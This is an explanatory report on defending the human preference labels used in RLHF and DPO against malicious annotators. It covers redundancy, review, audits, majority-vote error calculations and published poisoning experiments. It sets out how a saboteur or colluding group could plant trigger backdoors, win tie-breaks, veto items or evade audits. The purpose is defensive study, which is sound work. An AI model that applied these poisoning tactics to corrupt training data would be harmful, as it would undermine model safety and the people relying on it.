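# Redundant Labels, Reviewers and Audits as Defenses Against Malicious Annotators

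## How human labels reach a model and how an annotator can corrupt them

An annotator is someone a company pays to label, compare, rate or write the examples that train an AI model. A malicious annotator gives wrong labels on purpose. Redundant labels, reviewers and audits all defend against this by having one person check another's work.

Such checks are necessary because labeling projects involve too many people for a project owner to know each one well enough to trust them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The paper also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models. The practice continued in September 2026, when *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*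 (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, cited an internal document according to which some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors.

### What annotators produce and how a model learns from it

Annotators supply two main kinds of data. A demonstration is an example answer that an annotator writes for a model to imitate. A preference label records which of two model answers an annotator judged better.

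*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of how the two fit together. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to imitate demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how much the annotators would like that answer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

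The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a similar loss can train the language model directly. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. An RLHF project can test its reward model for strange preferences before using it, but a DPO project has no reward model to test.

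Both losses react strongly to a flipped label. Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points above the worse one. An honest label then changes the model with a weight of σ(−2), about 0.12. A flipped label has a weight of σ(2), about 0.88, which is seven times as much. Training puts most weight on the examples that the model seems to get wrong, and a flipped label on an easy pair is exactly that kind of example. (How many flipped labels it takes to do real harm is a separate question.)

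### One comparison from queue to training

For example, a user asks for code that stores passwords. Answer A scrambles each password before saving it, as it should. Answer B saves the passwords as plain text but comes with a friendlier explanation. The correct label for the project is "A is better".

The pair waits in a queue until an annotator receives it. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users and pick their next task from a dashboard. Where annotators can choose, a malicious one can look for items worth corrupting, and a colluding group (malicious annotators who coordinate their labels) can arrange to work on the same item. Random assignment removes this choice by having the system draw who labels or reviews each item.

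The annotator then reads the prompt and both answers and chooses between them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators gave a score from −3 to 3, with no zero, and a reason of one or two sentences. Redundancy, the number of people who label the same item without seeing each other's labels, matters at this step. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a redundancy of one, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to cost. Wang and colleagues required three to five annotators per item, kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the item if those three were more than 2 points apart. This rule throws out the odd score if one annotator out of five strongly prefers the plain-text answer and the other four prefer A, but if three of the five collude, it keeps their scores and throws out the two honest ones.

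Next, a reviewer may look at the finished work and approve it, return it or change it. The labeling company Scale AI put every annotation in the earlier dataset described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. Whether a reviewer would stop the password label depends on whether the reviewer knows how software should store passwords.

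After the label joins the dataset, an audit can still catch it. Someone the project trusts checks a sample of one annotator's finished work, mainly to assess the annotator rather than the individual items. Projects also mix in unmarked gold items, which have known answers. When an annotator does badly, the project can delete everything that person contributed. During the work on HelpSteer2, Scale AI removed the annotations of people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. These removals, other checks and the researchers' own filtering together excluded about half of all annotations. Removing an annotator's labels is easy before training. Afterwards, their influence is spread across the model's parameters, and deleting them from the dataset no longer removes it.

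### Four sources of bad labels

A label can differ from the one the project wants because of honest disagreement, carelessness, spam for pay or sabotage.

Honest annotators often disagree. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, and some change is expected because participants were judging which answer they personally would like to receive.

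Agreement rates give a rough estimate of honest accuracy, the share of items that an honest annotator labels as the project intends. If every comparison has one intended label, and all annotators have the same accuracy p and err independently, then two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% therefore implies a p of about 84%.

There is not always one intended label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment from annotators who represent the wider population. A deviating label is an error in the first case, but in the second, disagreement is part of what the project set out to collect, and a filter that rewards agreement deletes it. The defenses against malicious annotators mostly assume an intended label, so they fit the password question far better than a question about which poem is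 more moving.

Careless annotators are tired or short of time, and don't intend to deceive anyone. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that quotes the newspaper's reporting, describes a rater of Google's models who had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. The usual remedy is the attention check. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI judges for video, made 10% of the items trivial questions and discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed one.

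Spammers want to be paid without doing the work. Futurism, citing internal documents that Inc. obtained, reported that contributors flooded a Scale AI program for training Google's systems with gibberish, false information and text from GPT models in 2023 and 2024, and in many cases still got paid. More recently, Cox found that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for submitting AI-written work; other contractors are assigned to spot it. Random clicking is easier to detect statistically than AI-written work. According to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a spammer who answers at random gives each answer equally often whatever the correct answer is, and a project can compute a score for that pattern.

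Saboteurs want to make the model worse or make it behave in a particular way. Public evidence of this is thin. One contractor, who has worked on training models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random, so one annotator can be both a spammer and a saboteur. Given that hundreds of other people also rate results, the contractor said, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes". This single anonymous account doesn't establish how common sabotage is or whether it changed any model.

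The contractor's doubt is only partly an argument for redundancy. The other raters among those hundreds of people dilute the sabotage either way, but they can correct a false label only if several of them label the same item and outvote it. If each person labels different items, the false label enters the dataset as one wrong example among many right ones.

### Why a defense against error can miss a saboteur

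Careless annotators and spammers do not choose their errors with a goal in mind, so a sample of their work fairly represents the rest. A saboteur can corrupt selected items and label everything else honestly.

*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) models a worker's skill and intention separately. A worker with skill d can solve a task of difficulty t with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(d − t))), where a varies from worker to worker. An honest worker who can solve the task gives the right answer, and a simple adversary who can solve it deliberately gives a wrong one. A "crafty" adversary also has a threshold below d, and answers correctly on tasks easier than the threshold, deliberately answers wrongly on tasks between the threshold and d, and can only guess on tasks above d. The paper's experiments covered only the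 simple adversary, so the crafty one is hypothetical, although its strategy doesn't require much cunning.

Trivial attention checks are too weak to be a useful defense, because a crafty annotator passes all of them. Accuracy scores are only slightly better. If an annotator who is 84% accurate when labeling honestly reverses two labels in every hundred, always on security questions, measured accuracy falls to about 82%. An audit of 100 items has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it can't reliably detect that drop. The audit would have to concentrate on security questions to have much chance of detecting it.

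Statistical methods for combining labels have a related weakness. Many build on the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each annotator fixed error rates and assumes that, given the true answer, annotators' errors are independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) defines adversaries as annotators who look at the data and depart from this model in any way they like. Collusion undermines the independence assumption. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* explains that collusion can be especially damaging to methods that assume independence, because they count colluding annotators' agreement as corroboration. Researchers have built algorithms that try to filter out colluding groups as outliers.

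Staying hidden limits what a saboteur can achieve. *Cheems* (2025), which built Chinese-language data for reward models, used professional annotators who each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. At that pace, a saboteur who corrupts 2% of items produces fewer than one bad label a day, or roughly 200 in a working year. A check that never catches a careful saboteur can therefore still be worth having if it forces the saboteur to corrupt so few labels.

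### Repetition and inspection

One person can check another's work in two basic ways. In independent repetition, a second person does the same task without seeing the first answer, and the project compares the results. Redundant labels work this way, and so do gold items, except that the project settles the comparison answer in advance. In inspection, a reviewer or auditor looks at the finished work and judges whether it is acceptable.

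Projects can easily check preference labels by giving the same comparison to several annotators and seeing whether their choices match. This works poorly for demonstrations, because even honest annotators will write different answers to the same prompt. Projects that buy demonstrations therefore depend mainly on inspecting them.

Repetition fails when malicious annotators outnumber honest ones on an item, or when the honest annotators split and a single malicious vote decides. Inspection fails when the inspector overlooks the problem, which is a real risk because the inspector starts from an existing answer, perhaps with a plausible reason attached, whereas a second annotator has to form a judgment alone. An inspector who has the power to change labels can also be malicious.

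Many projects combine the two. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test set for AI judges, two annotators assessed each response independently. A third person then inspected every disagreement and about a third of the agreements. A lone saboteur whose partner gives the correct label therefore always triggers an inspection. But if two colluding annotators are assigned the same response, they can agree on a wrong label, and about two-thirds of the time nobody will check it. The annotators for *Cheems* also worked independently in pairs, but they then discussed their differences and passed on only the significant disagreements they could not settle. Discussion clears up honest misunderstandings, but it also gives a saboteur the chance to talk an honest partner out of the right answer, and the record then shows that the two agreed.

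## Deciding how many corrupted labels are tolerable

Some false labels will get past any set of checks, so a project owner has to decide how many to tolerate. The best evidence comes from poisoning experiments, in which researchers corrupt a known share of a dataset, train a model on it and measure how the model changes. The share needed for a serious effect ranges from 0.5% to 25% or more, depending mainly on the attacker's goal and the model.

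### The first experiments

Many poisoning experiments try to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who writes harmful prompts, ends them with a trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this attack on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

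Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) was enough to make the reward model unreliable when the trigger was present. Before poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test cases, with or without the trigger. Afterwards, it did so in only 42.5% of cases with the trigger. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

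The language model trained against that reward model was harder to corrupt. The trigger produced harmful answers on all kinds of topics only once poisoning reached 5%. At 3% the attack normally failed, but it worked when the researchers poisoned only conversations about murder, or when they ran the reinforcement learning stage twice.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added new comparisons to two public datasets instead of flipping existing labels. The imagined attacker wanted a model to mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favorably or unfavorably, and used no trigger word. The added comparisons came to 1% of the larger dataset and 4.6% of the smaller one. Reward models based on Google's FLAN-T5 scored the planted answers above the original preferred answers about 90% of the time on the larger dataset, up from 65%, and 88% of the time on the smaller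 one, up from 22%.

The effect carried over to the 11-billion-parameter language model in 18 of 24 attacks. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions became more frequent during training and ended up in at least 10% of answers. Ten of the twelve favorable campaigns reached at least 95%, while five of the unfavorable ones stayed at 3% or below. The 1% figure understates the amount of planted data because the planted answers also served as demonstrations, making up 5.1% of those for the larger dataset.

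The lowest figure for DPO comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*. They used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr, with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, about the same as with 4% poisoned at random.

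That 0.5% result applies only to an attacker who uses a model already trained on the clean data to choose which labels to corrupt. An ordinary annotator would rarely have such a model, and one built for a different system might not help much, since the most damaging labels for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma. Random poisoning at 0.5% gave a score of 2.26, no worse than at 0.1%. Without a trigger, even well-chosen labels had to make up about 25% of the data for the attack to work.

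These three studies used models that are now several generations old, and none simulated redundancy, review or audits. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three ways of filtering the finished dataset, but none worked reliably, which is a reason to stop false labels before they enter the data.

### Results from 2026

Recent experiments have not produced a single, more precise threshold. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes DPO runs in which 10% of the comparisons favored answers with a negative stance toward AI. On new prompts, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% of the time with a Qwen model. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success rates in models that process images, with only 2% of the data poisoned. That attack makes invisible changes to the images and leaves the labels alone, so having more people label each item would not expose it.

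In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels on a small share of about 102,000 safety-related comparisons, then used the data to train reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The models' safety scores dropped sharply, but their scores for general conversation barely changed. A project owner who looks only at average quality could miss this kind of damage.

Two papers by the same three researchers study flipped labels in DPO. In one of them, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), flipping 7 of 50 comparisons, or 10 of 401, was enough to move a small model close to a chosen target. The researchers chose targets they knew that many flips could reach, so the tests show that a few flips can steer a small model precisely, but not that they can make a large model harmful.

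Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study defenses in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They then measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference. Random flips moved the model by 0.041, while the same number of flips aimed at a particular target moved it by 0.289, about seven times as far.

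A standard correction for random labeling errors cut the first figure to 0.010 but raised the second to 1.079. A project that treats sabotage as random error can therefore do worse than one that makes no correction.

The researchers' own method discards the comparisons whose labels could do the most damage if someone had flipped them. It reduced the effect of one attack from 0.155 to 0.018, but it made another slightly more damaging unless they also penalized the model for moving far from its starting point. When few labels are false, these defenses can do more harm than the attack because they also discard or distort good data. They also need an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, which has to come from the checks on annotators because training methods can't supply it.

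### Why the thresholds differ

A reward model is easier to corrupt than the language model trained with it. The reward model learns directly from the false labels, but the language model learns harmful behavior only if it sometimes writes harmful answers and the reward model scores them highly. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a clean reward model rarely picked answers with the planted mentions unless most of the answers contained them. They suggest using separate sources for reward-model data and demonstrations.

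DPO also leaves a gap between learning a preference and acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, both models learned to favor the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs but wrote such answers much less often on new prompts.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was more fragile than RLHF only against carefully chosen labels. With randomly chosen labels, both needed about 4% to 5% poisoning for a backdoor. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) suggests on theoretical grounds that DPO can even have an advantage when the attacker wants a model very different from the starting one, because DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does.

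How many corrupted labels a project can tolerate depends most on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to make a model more harmful in general must overcome thousands of honest labels that teach the opposite. Honest labels do little to counteract a backdoor, because the examples they cover rarely contain the trigger. However, an annotator can only insert an unusual trigger by writing or editing prompts. Rando and Tramèr's attack requires control over both the prompt and the comparison of answers, and they point out that a project could assign these tasks to different people.

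### Share or absolute number

More honest data does not always make an attack harder, so a threshold expressed as a percentage can be misleading. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

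The main experiments concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with demonstrations. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned demonstrations and hardly changed as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test preference labels.

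Rando and Tramèr concluded that, for preference labels, the share of poisoned data probably matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. When they ran reinforcement learning twice on data with 3% poisoning, the model saw more poisoned prompts in total than in one run at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. The evidence is limited, and it is indirect because seeing the same prompt twice is not the same as seeing two different ones.

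A result from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* helps explain when each measure applies. For a simplified form of DPO, the number of flips an attacker needs is at least

(G − ε) / 2β

where G is the strength with which the clean data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and β is the DPO setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. G adds up the pull of every clean comparison. If the attacker wants to change behavior that honest labels cover, twice as much clean data means roughly twice the pull, and the attacker needs about the same share as before. If the target is a trigger that honest data never contains, extra clean data adds little pull, and the absolute number matters more.

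A large project should limit both the share and the number of false labels. A 0.5% limit allows 150 false labels among 30,000 comparisons, but 1,500 among 300,000. Keeping the limit near 150 in the larger project costs more but avoids assuming that the harm depends on the share. The limit should be stricter for demonstrations. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 100 poisoned demonstrations made a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

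### A target for an example project

Consider a project with the following assumed figures:

- 30,000 comparisons and 200 annotators, of whom 10 collude
- honest accuracy of 95% on clear items and 75% on contested ones
- a price of $2 per label and $4 per review

With one label per item, labeling costs $60,000 and each annotator handles 150 items. The colluding group controls 1,500 items, or 5%. The table lists each experimental threshold with the number of annotators who would have to corrupt all their labels to reach it.

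| Share | False labels | Annotators needed | Effect found at this share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 150 | 1 | Reward model fails when the trigger is present | Rando and Tramèr |
| 3% | 900 | 6 | Backdoor in the final model, for one topic | Rando and Tramèr |
| 5% | 1,500 | 10 | Backdoor in the final model, for all topics | Rando and Tramèr |
| 25% | 7,500 | 50 | General harmfulness under DPO, without a trigger | Pathmanathan and colleagues |

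A reasonable target is to let malicious annotators corrupt no more than 0.5% of the final labels, or 150 items. This is a tenth of the share that produced a general backdoor in the final RLHF model. The margin is useful because newer models may learn from fewer examples, and longer training made the attacks stronger in both RLHF and DPO. Still, 0.5% is not a proven safe level, since Rando and Tramèr's reward model had already failed at that share and they tested no lower one. A project that lets annotators write prompts has more reason to set a lower target than one that supplies its own.

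The target excludes honest mistakes, which are far more common. At the assumed accuracies, honest annotators would mislabel 5% of clear items and 25% of contested ones. Many of these mistakes partly cancel out because they point in different directions, while a colluding group's false labels all push the same way. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may resist small amounts of poisoning because it must already handle so much disagreement between annotators.

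The owner can now work out how much the checks have to stop. If m of n annotators are malicious, each corrupts a share c of their labels, and a share s of those false labels survives the checks, then the corrupted share of the dataset is

(m / n) × c × s

For ten colluding annotators who corrupt everything, this is 0.05 × 1 × s. Keeping it at or below 0.005 requires s to be at most 0.1, so the checks must stop at least nine out of ten false labels. If fear of audits makes the group corrupt only 2% of its labels, 30 false labels, or 0.1% of the dataset, get through even if the checks catch none.

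The limit should also apply to each sensitive subject separately. Suppose 1,000 of the 30,000 comparisons are about computer security. If all 150 tolerated false labels were among them, 15% of the security labels would be false. Applying the 0.5% limit to the security comparisons separately would allow only five.

### Three attackers to plan for

The simplest attacker is one annotator working alone. In the example, this person labels 150 items, enough to use up the whole tolerance. Having several people label each item makes this much harder.

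A colluding group can still outvote the honest annotators. Its ten members could all be accounts run by one person. The attack also requires little money, since the project pays the group $3,000 for its 1,500 labels.

The third attacker is a malicious reviewer. A reviewer who checks ten annotators' work sees 1,500 items, as many as the entire colluding group labels. If the reviewer can change labels without anyone else looking at them, they could corrupt 5% of the dataset even if every annotator is honest.

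## Choosing how many people label each item

The obvious defense against a lone malicious annotator is to have several people label each item and keep the majority's answer. This works well on clear items. On contested items, a third label reduces the total number of wrong labels but slightly increases the part that malicious annotators cause.

### The error of a majority vote

Let p be the probability that one label is wrong, and assume that annotators err independently. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two labels are wrong or all three are. Any of the three annotators could be the one who is right, so the error is

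3p²(1 − p) + p³

A majority of five is wrong if three, four or five labels are wrong:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of this formula to find the smallest number of labels that keeps the error below a chosen limit. It shows that going from any odd number of labels to the next odd number reduces the error as long as p is below one half.

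In the example, honest annotators mislabel 25% of contested items. Suppose that 5% of annotators are malicious and always choose the wrong answer. The chance that a random label is wrong is then 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1, or 28.75%, so the attackers add 3.75 percentage points of error. With three labels per item, the majority is wrong on about 20.0% of items, compared with 15.6% if every annotator is honest. Using three labels instead of one therefore reduces total error by almost nine points but increases the error the attackers add from 3.75 to 4.4 points.

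On clear items, where honest annotators are wrong 5% of the time, the attackers add 4.75 percentage points to the error rate with one label per item and 1.9 with three. The table extends the calculation to nine labels.

| Labels per item | Contested: total error | Contested: added by attackers | Clear: total error | Clear: added by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.75% | 3.75 points | 9.75% | 4.75 points |
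| 3 | 20.04% | 4.42 points | 2.67% | 1.94 points |
| 5 | 14.69% | 4.34 points | 0.80% | 0.68 points |
| 7 | 11.04% | 3.99 points | 0.25% | 0.23 points |
| 9 | 8.42% | 3.53 points | 0.08% | 0.08 points |

On contested items, the attackers' contribution doesn't drop below its single-label level until nine people label each item. Even clear items need seven labels each to meet the 0.5% target. Majority voting alone is therefore an expensive way to reach the target.

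### The deciding vote

Attackers gain on contested items because honest annotators often disagree about them. Two honest annotators who are each 75% accurate disagree on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of items. A malicious third annotator casts the deciding vote on all of these. An honest third annotator would get three-quarters of them right, so replacing that person with an attacker changes 28.1% of items from right to wrong.

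With one label per item, an attacker turns 75% of the items they label from right to wrong. Three labels per item reduce this to 28.1%, but the attacker labels three times as many items, so they corrupt more items in total. For every 100 items they would have labeled under the single-label scheme, the number corrupted rises from 75 to about 84.4. Deciding votes account for about 3.8 of the 4.4 percentage points that attackers add to the error rate. The rest comes from captured items, on which malicious annotators alone form the majority.

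The same reasoning works for any odd number of labels, n. If there are only a few attackers, each point that they add to the error of a single label adds this many points to the error of the majority:

n × (probability that the other n − 1 labels split evenly)

For three labels, this is 6p(1 − p), which equals 1 when p is about 21%. Using three labels therefore reduces the effect of a small number of attackers only when the honest error rate is below about 21%. If 5% of annotators are malicious, the cutoff drops to about 19%. With five labels and a few attackers, it is about 24%.

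In the example, going from one label per item to three removes most of a lone saboteur's influence on clear items, which have an obvious answer, but none of it on contested ones. With one label per item, the saboteur labels 150 items and changes the outcome on about 143 if all are clear, or 113 if all are contested. With three labels per item, the saboteur labels 450 items and changes the outcome on about 41 if all are clear, or 127 if all are contested.

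A saboteur's deciding vote is also hard to notice afterwards, because it is always on the winning side. If a project scores annotators by how often they agree with the majority, the vote raises the saboteur's score and lowers that of the honest annotator who was right.

### Rules for handling disagreement

Always collecting three labels wastes money, because the third can't change the result when the first two agree. A project can collect two labels and ask for a third only if they differ, which leaves the error rate unchanged. Honest annotators' first two labels differ on 37.5% of contested items and 9.5% of clear ones, so this method needs an average of 2.375 labels per contested item and 2.095 per clear item.

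This saving creates a risk if the third annotator can tell that the first two disagreed, perhaps because tie-breaks arrive in a separate queue or pay more. A saboteur can then label everything else honestly and lie only on tie-breaks, where the lie always succeeds. Tie-breaks should therefore look like ordinary items or go to people the project trusts.

A stricter rule continues until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, give its accuracy as

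φ^δ / (1 + φ^δ)

where δ is the required lead and φ is the odds that one vote is correct. At 75% accuracy, φ is 3. A lead of two gives 90% accuracy for an average of 3.2 votes, and a lead of three gives 96.4% for about 5.6. With 5% of annotators malicious, a lead of three leaves 6.2% of contested items wrong, of which the attackers add 2.6 points. That is better than the 3.5 points they add to a fixed vote of nine, and it takes fewer labels, because the rule spends extra votes only where people disagree.

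The formula requires annotators who vote without seeing each other's answers, independent draws from a large pool of annotators, and a reasonable estimate of their average accuracy. The rule was once a standard option on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis report that users criticized its lack of guarantees, objecting that a result of 7 to 2 is not the same as one of 6 to 1, and that the platform eventually removed it.

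Some projects keep only items on which everyone agrees. The table compares the rules on contested items, again with 5% of annotators always choosing the wrong answer.

| Rule | Labels per item | Items kept | Wrong labels among those kept | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 3 | 100% | 20.0% | The deciding vote when honest annotators split |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 2.4 | 100% | 20.0% | A certain win on any tie-break they recognize |
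| Vote until one answer leads by three | 6.2 | 100% | 6.2% | A way to increase costs |
| Three labels, all must agree | 3 | 38.5% | 6.2% | A veto |
| Two labels, both must agree | 2 | 59.0% | 14.0% | A veto |

Requiring unanimity makes it hard to insert a false label. With three labels per item, a lone attacker succeeds only when both honest annotators are also wrong, which happens on 6.25% of contested items and 0.25% of clear ones. But any one annotator can get a good item dropped by disagreeing. The share of clear items that end up in the dataset with the correct label falls from 85.7% when everyone is honest to 73.5% when 5% of annotators are malicious.

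A saboteur can attack a model just by deleting good examples. For instance, they can keep it bad at computer security by removing the examples that would teach it to do better. A check that looks only for false labels won't catch this, because the remaining labels may all be correct.

The rules for HelpSteer3-Preference gave each annotator a particularly strong veto. Besides giving a score from −3 to 3, annotators could mark both answers as invalid, and Wang and colleagues removed every item that even one annotator marked this way. Under that rule, one annotator in the example project could delete up to 450 items, or 1.5% of the data. Marking all 450 as invalid would be conspicuous, but marking only the 15 or so security questions that one person would normally receive might not be.

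When an item has only three labels, the HelpSteer3 scoring rule gives a lone attacker two more options. If the honest scores are 2 and 2, a score of −3 makes the spread too wide and gets the item removed. If they are 1 and 1, a mild −1 brings the rounded average to 0, and the researchers didn't train their reward models on items with a score of 0. Neither option works against four honest annotators who agree.

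Sending disputed items to someone the project trusts is safer than dropping them. If that costs too much, the project should at least record the subject of each item it drops and which annotators' votes caused the drop.

### Giving some annotators more weight

Majority voting treats every annotator alike, even if some have a much better record than others. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, worked out how much a project can gain by learning whom to trust. They measure the quality of a workforce as

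q = average of (2a − 1)²

where a is one worker's accuracy. Someone who guesses at random contributes 0 and someone who is always right contributes 1. To bring the error down to ε, a project needs a number of labels per item proportional to

(1/q) × log(1/ε)

For simple majority voting, the number of labels needed grows with 1/q² instead in the worst case. If q halves, their method needs about twice as many labels, while majority voting may need four times as many.

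Their method assigns items at random, then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each worker's reliability. Answers from workers who currently seem reliable get more weight, and each worker's weight rises or falls according to how well that person's other answers match the estimates. In a test with 28 Mechanical Turk workers and 50 questions about similar colors, the method began to outperform majority voting at around eight labels per item.

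The formula shows how the number of labels needed grows, but it doesn't give a practical number to use. The version with proven constants would require more than 400 labels per contested item to reach an error of 5%.

The result also depends on the attackers being of a kind that is easy to beat. In the example, ten attackers who are always wrong raise q on contested items from 0.25 to 0.2875, because a worker who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, once the method has learned to reverse their answers. However, the model assumes that each worker's accuracy is the same on every item. A saboteur who labels honestly except on security items earns a high weight, which then also applies to their false labels on those items.

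Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated a system that combines such weights with a flexible number of labels. It asks more workers until it is 90% confident in an answer, and if it can't reach that level, it turns to an expert at five times the cost. Majority voting reached 71% accuracy with an average of 21 labels per question. Weighting votes by each worker's past agreement with the group raised this to 78%. The methods that tracked confidence did better still, and their costs fell as they learned about the workers. But the simulated adversaries averaged only 15% accuracy across all questions, so the system could detect them from their records.

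*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) offers a simpler procedure for weighting annotators' votes, suited to projects that want to avoid complicated software. It performed at least as well as the leading methods of the time and ran about a hundred times faster.

Karger and colleagues also found that choosing each question based on earlier answers brings no major saving in the worst case. Skipping unnecessary third labels still cuts the cost by about a fifth, but it doesn't change how quickly the number of labels needed grows. Their finding assumes that workers are anonymous and never return. A company that employs the same 200 people for months can learn who is reliable and benefit more from choosing whom to ask.

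### Skipping repeat labels or labeling more items

Repeat labels are often unnecessary when questions are easy. Liao and colleagues studied about a million responses from 94 annotators to yes-or-no questions about street images, such as whether an object was a person. Each question had 5 to 12 responses, and only 4.2% of responses differed from the majority. They built a model to predict whether an annotator would disagree with the majority on a given image. They then simulated a system that cancels a planned label if the model predicts disagreement and the question already has at least three votes that nearly all agree. The system skipped 35% of the labels and still reached the same majority answer on more than 99.9% of questions.

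That result measures agreement with the full majority vote, which can be wrong. The questions were also much easier than most preference comparisons. Three honest annotators with 75% accuracy all agree on only 44% of items, so the system would have fewer labels to cancel.

Canceling labels from annotators who are likely to disagree could do harm when a group is colluding. If three colluding annotators happen to vote first, the system may accept their answer and cancel the honest votes that would have contradicted it. A project that skips labels should choose which ones to skip without regard to who is likely to disagree.

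A more basic objection is that the money for repeat labels could pay for labeling more items. Shimizu and Wakabayashi tested this with simulated workers in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models* (2022). With the total number of labels fixed, they compared one label on many items with 5, 20 or 50 labels on fewer items. For recognizing images and finding names in text, one label per item gave the best model in nearly every setting. Their explanation is that training already works like a majority vote across similar examples.

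The exception was a model pretrained on large amounts of text before it was trained on movie reviews. For that model, redundancy made little difference either way. Language models and reward models also start from pretraining, so this result is probably the more relevant one for preference labels.

The simulated workers made random errors, but a colluding group's errors don't cancel out, so the comparison is different for such a group. With 90,000 labels, the example project could label 90,000 items once or 30,000 items three times. If all the items are clear, the attackers add about 4,300 wrong labels with single labeling and 580 with triple labeling. If all are contested, they add about 3,400 with single labeling and 1,300 with triple. On contested items, single labeling therefore lets the attackers make a slightly smaller share of the final labels wrong, but a much larger number. The number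 matters for attacks, such as triggers, that honest data doesn't counteract.

### How often annotators agree in practice

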